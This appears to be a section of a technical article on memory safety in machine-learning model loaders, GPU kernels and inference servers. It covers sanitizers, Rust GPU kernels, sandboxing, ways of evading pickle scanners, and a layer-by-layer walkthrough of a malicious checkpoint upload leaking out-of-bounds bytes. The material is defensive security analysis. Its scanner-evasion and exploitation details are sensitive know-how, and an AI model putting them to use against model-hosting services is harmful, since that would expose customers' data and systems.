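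To measure the overhead of safer code, the same researchers had an AI agent write and optimise CUDA kernels for 11 tasks, with and without a rule that every accepted kernel must pass verification. Kernels written under the rule kept 99% of the average speed-up achieved without it. Without the rule, only 12 of 77 final kernels passed verification, although all of them gave correct results on the benchmark's own shapes. Repairs such as 64-bit arithmetic had no measurable effect on speed. The main overhead was verification itself, which took a median of 12 minutes per run.

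None of those 11 tasks reads indices from a tensor to decide where to write, and such indices are harder to check without slowing the code. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) tested bounds checks in cuTile Rust, a system for writing GPU kernels in Rust. Checking every access slowed matrix multiplication by 17% and attention, a central operation in language models, by 22%. These slowdowns fell to 0% and 2% when the compiler removed the checks it could prove unnecessary and moved others out of loops or onto the CPU, where they run before the kernel starts.

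The compiler can't move a check out of the kernel if the check depends on a value that the kernel loads from GPU memory. The positions in a sparse tensor and the indices in ScatterNd are such values, so index checks are likely to add the most overhead to the operators that need them most.

Checking indices once at load time, as for `g_idx`, avoids that slowdown but doesn't protect against indices that the model computes later. Even one check takes time, which is why PyTorch stopped checking sparse tensors when loading them.

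### How a sanitizer detects a bad access

AddressSanitizer, which Christou and colleagues used to examine IvySyn's crashes, is the best-known tool for making a sanitizer build, a version of a C or C++ program with extra checks for testing. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, describe its main data structure, shadow memory, which has one byte for every 8 bytes of the program's memory:

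shadow address = (address / 8, rounded down) + a fixed offset

A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all 8 bytes. A value k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k bytes, and a negative value means it may use none. Before each memory access, the inserted code looks up the shadow byte and stops the program if the access isn't allowed.

The sanitizer also replaces the memory allocator with one that surrounds each block with redzones, strips of memory that the program may not use. When the program frees a block, the allocator marks the whole block unusable and delays its reuse, which exposes many use-after-free errors.

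One example is the checkpoint that declares 48 bytes for the 3 by 4 tensor but contains only 20. The 20-byte block fills two 8-byte groups and half of a third, so its shadow bytes are 0, 0 and 4. Element (1,1) begins at byte 20, the fifth byte of the third group. Only the first four bytes of that group are usable, so the sanitizer stops the program at the instruction that would read the element.

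Some errors get past this check:

- An access can jump over the redzone. If a full 48-byte tensor has a 32-byte redzone after it, row 3 falls inside the redzone, but row 7 begins 32 bytes beyond it and may land in another valid block.
- An invalid index can stay inside the block, as (0,5) does.
- A tensor can be a view of part of a larger block. In one of *KernelArmor*'s examples, a GPU kernel reads eight numbers from a view that contains one. A tool that knows only where the whole block ends can't detect this.
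- The program can use freed memory after the allocator has given it to something else.

GPU tools miss more errors. *KernelArmor* reports that NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer caught 20 of 56 deliberate GPU memory errors, while the paper's own system caught all of them. A clean run under Compute Sanitizer is therefore fairly weak evidence that a kernel is safe.

Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed standard CPU benchmarks by 73% on average and increased memory use 3.4 times. Checking only writes reduced the slowdown to 26%. LLVM's current documentation gives a typical slowdown of 2 times, and *LiteRSan* (2025) gives 2 to 3 times. A company that ran its model servers with AddressSanitizer might need about twice as many machines for the same work.

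The sanitizer slows programs down, and LLVM also warns that the sanitizer's runtime library is not meant for production and may itself weaken a program's security. The sanitizer also stops the program at the first error, so an otherwise harmless stray read causes an outage.

Newer designs may reduce this overhead. *PTSan* (2026) reports 1.4% more memory on average, whereas older designs expanded one small benchmark program 34 to 37 times. PTSan can track only a limited number of objects at once, so developers have to measure whether their program stays within that limit.

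For now, projects usually rely on continuous fuzzing, running fuzzers on sanitizer builds as the code changes. The sanitizers then slow down test machines instead of users' machines. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects, including llama.cpp.

Continuous fuzzing can find bugs only in the code that the fuzzers reach. The crashes that Rohlf found in llama.cpp's RPC server kept ending runs before the fuzzer reached deeper code. Limiting message sizes in the test build prevents some of these crashes. Rohlf also turned off Apple's GPU code because fuzzing with it repeatedly froze the computer.

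Errors that depend on timing are also hard to find. Tokarev and Itach found the use-after-free in llama.cpp's server by reading the code and working out how two threads could overlap, then confirmed it with AddressSanitizer.

### Memory-safe languages and hardware

Rewriting a parser in Rust or Go turns most out-of-bounds accesses into crashes, unless the code bypasses the language's bounds checks, as Ollama's quantiser did. A file can still cause the parser to try to allocate too much memory. Rewriting the parser for one format is manageable, and the bounds checks take little time compared with reading gigabytes of weights.

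Replacing PyTorch's operators would be a much larger job because they contain far more native code. A further problem was that, according to Elibol and colleagues, Rust programmers had to use `unsafe` code for basic GPU techniques, such as sharing fast memory between threads.

cuTile Rust avoids this by dividing the output tensor into separate tiles before the kernel starts. Each tile has one owner, and only that owner can write to it. Rust's ordinary ownership rules then prevent two parts of the kernel from writing to the same place, and bounds checks handle the rest.

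Hugging Face used the system to build Grout, an engine for running Qwen3 language models. Of its 25 kernels, 22 are entirely safe code, and the other three contain six one-line `unsafe` blocks. Grout was about as fast as vLLM and SGLang, another popular server, although the tests covered only one request at a time.

Grout still uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's native library, for large matrix multiplications. Scatter operations also need `unsafe` code when the data determines where they write and the writes can't be kept within one tile. The safety guarantee also assumes that cuTile Rust's compiler and runtime are correct. Even so, a new engine can avoid most hand-written unsafe kernels, but existing frameworks would have to replace theirs one at a time.

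Hardware could protect old kernels without a rewrite. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a GPU that looks up the start and size of each memory block and checks accesses against them. In simulations, this slowed programs by 2.3% on average. The 28 test kernels came from scientific computing, 5G and graphics, so the slowdown for neural networks could be different. A software update can't add this protection to an existing GPU.

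### Isolation, authentication and updates

If these defences fail, the damage depends on what the compromised process can reach. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* treat models as memory-unsafe code and require a sandbox for any that process complex untrusted data, such as images. PyTorch and llama.cpp both advise running untrusted models in a container or virtual machine. A virtual machine is harder to escape than a container because it has its own operating-system kernel rather than sharing the host's, but it uses more computing resources.

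llamafile, a version of llama.cpp packaged as a single program, can sandbox itself. On Linux, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation, its server can answer connections after startup but can't open new ones, write files or start programs. It can still read any file that it could read before, unless the operator turns on a further restriction. An attacker who took over the server through a parser flaw couldn't send data to another machine, but might still get some out in the reply to a request.

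The same page states that "GPU mode gets no sandbox", because GPU drivers need access that the sandbox would block. Most production servers use a GPU, so they run without this protection. But parsing and converting a file rarely require a GPU, so a service can do that work in a sandboxed CPU process and pass only the resulting tensors to the GPU server.

Authentication keeps strangers from exploiting flaws that a request can trigger. For llama-server, Tokarev and Itach advise adding a proxy that checks each client's identity. This takes little work, but it doesn't stop a malicious customer or someone with a stolen key.

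Separating the loader can also make updates easier. The user in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* couldn't upgrade the main program. A separate converter could run a current version of PyTorch and convert checkpoints to safetensors files for the old program, so the old loader never reads an untrusted checkpoint.

### What model scanners miss

Many pickle scanners compare the functions named in a file with a denylist of dangerous ones. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrated two ways to evade this check: using a harmful function that isn't on the list, or reaching a listed one through a module the scanner allows. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tested 15 variants that called different functions. The scanner ModelScan detected 7 of them, and PickleScan detected 11.

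A longer list of function names wouldn't help detect inconsistent sizes. The checkpoint with 12 declared elements and 20 bytes of data uses the same functions as a valid checkpoint, and a scanner that reads only function names doesn't compare the declared size with the size of the data.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* introduces ModelShield, a tool that loads the file and monitors what happens. It produced no false alarms on one large test set but missed 37 malicious files, whose payloads either failed to run or did nothing visibly malicious. It would probably also miss a short out-of-bounds read, because such a read opens no file, starts no program and makes no network connection.

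A scanner could compare the sizes, which would be simple for a .pth file. Detecting a bad group number in a tensor like `g_idx` would require rules for each kind of model. The scanner's own parser also reads untrusted bytes, so it needs isolation too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that scanning can help, but its coverage is uneven and its results sometimes mislead users.

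### A corrupt upload, layer by layer

Suppose a company lets customers upload PyTorch checkpoints, converts them to safetensors, offers the converted files for download and runs the models on GPU servers. One customer uploads the checkpoint that declares 48 bytes but contains 20.

1. The upload page requires an account and limits the file's size. This attacker has an account, so the file gets through, but the company knows who sent it. Without this layer, strangers could try any number of files anonymously.
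2. The scanner finds only approved names and passes the file. This failure gains the attacker nothing except access to the loader.
3. The restricted loader in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later should reject the file because its sizes disagree. If the company still uses 2.9.1, the attacker gets a tensor that extends 28 bytes past its memory.
4. The converter copies all 48 bytes into a valid safetensors file, so no later check of the format can find the stray bytes, and the attacker can download them. In a converter that handles everyone's files in one long-running process, they might come from another customer's model. If the company starts a new process for each file and gives it no secrets, they can come only from the attacker's own file or from the program's internal data.
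5. The sandbox matters most if a different flaw, such as the `SETITEM` defect, lets the attacker run code in the converter. With no network, one readable input and one writable output folder, that code can waste processor time and write a false result. If the sandbox fails, the attacker can reach whatever the host machine can, perhaps including other customers' models, stored passwords and the internal network.
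6. The GPU server has to treat the converted file as untrusted, because the attacker's code may have written it. It should check the format again and compare any index tensors with the sizes they refer to. If it misses a bad index, a kernel may read or write outside its memory, probably with no sandbox around it. On a server that runs only this customer's model, the likely result is a crash or wrong answers to the customer's own requests. On a shared server, the attacker might also disrupt other customers' requests or read their data. Separate servers reduce that risk, but the company needs more GPUs to run them.
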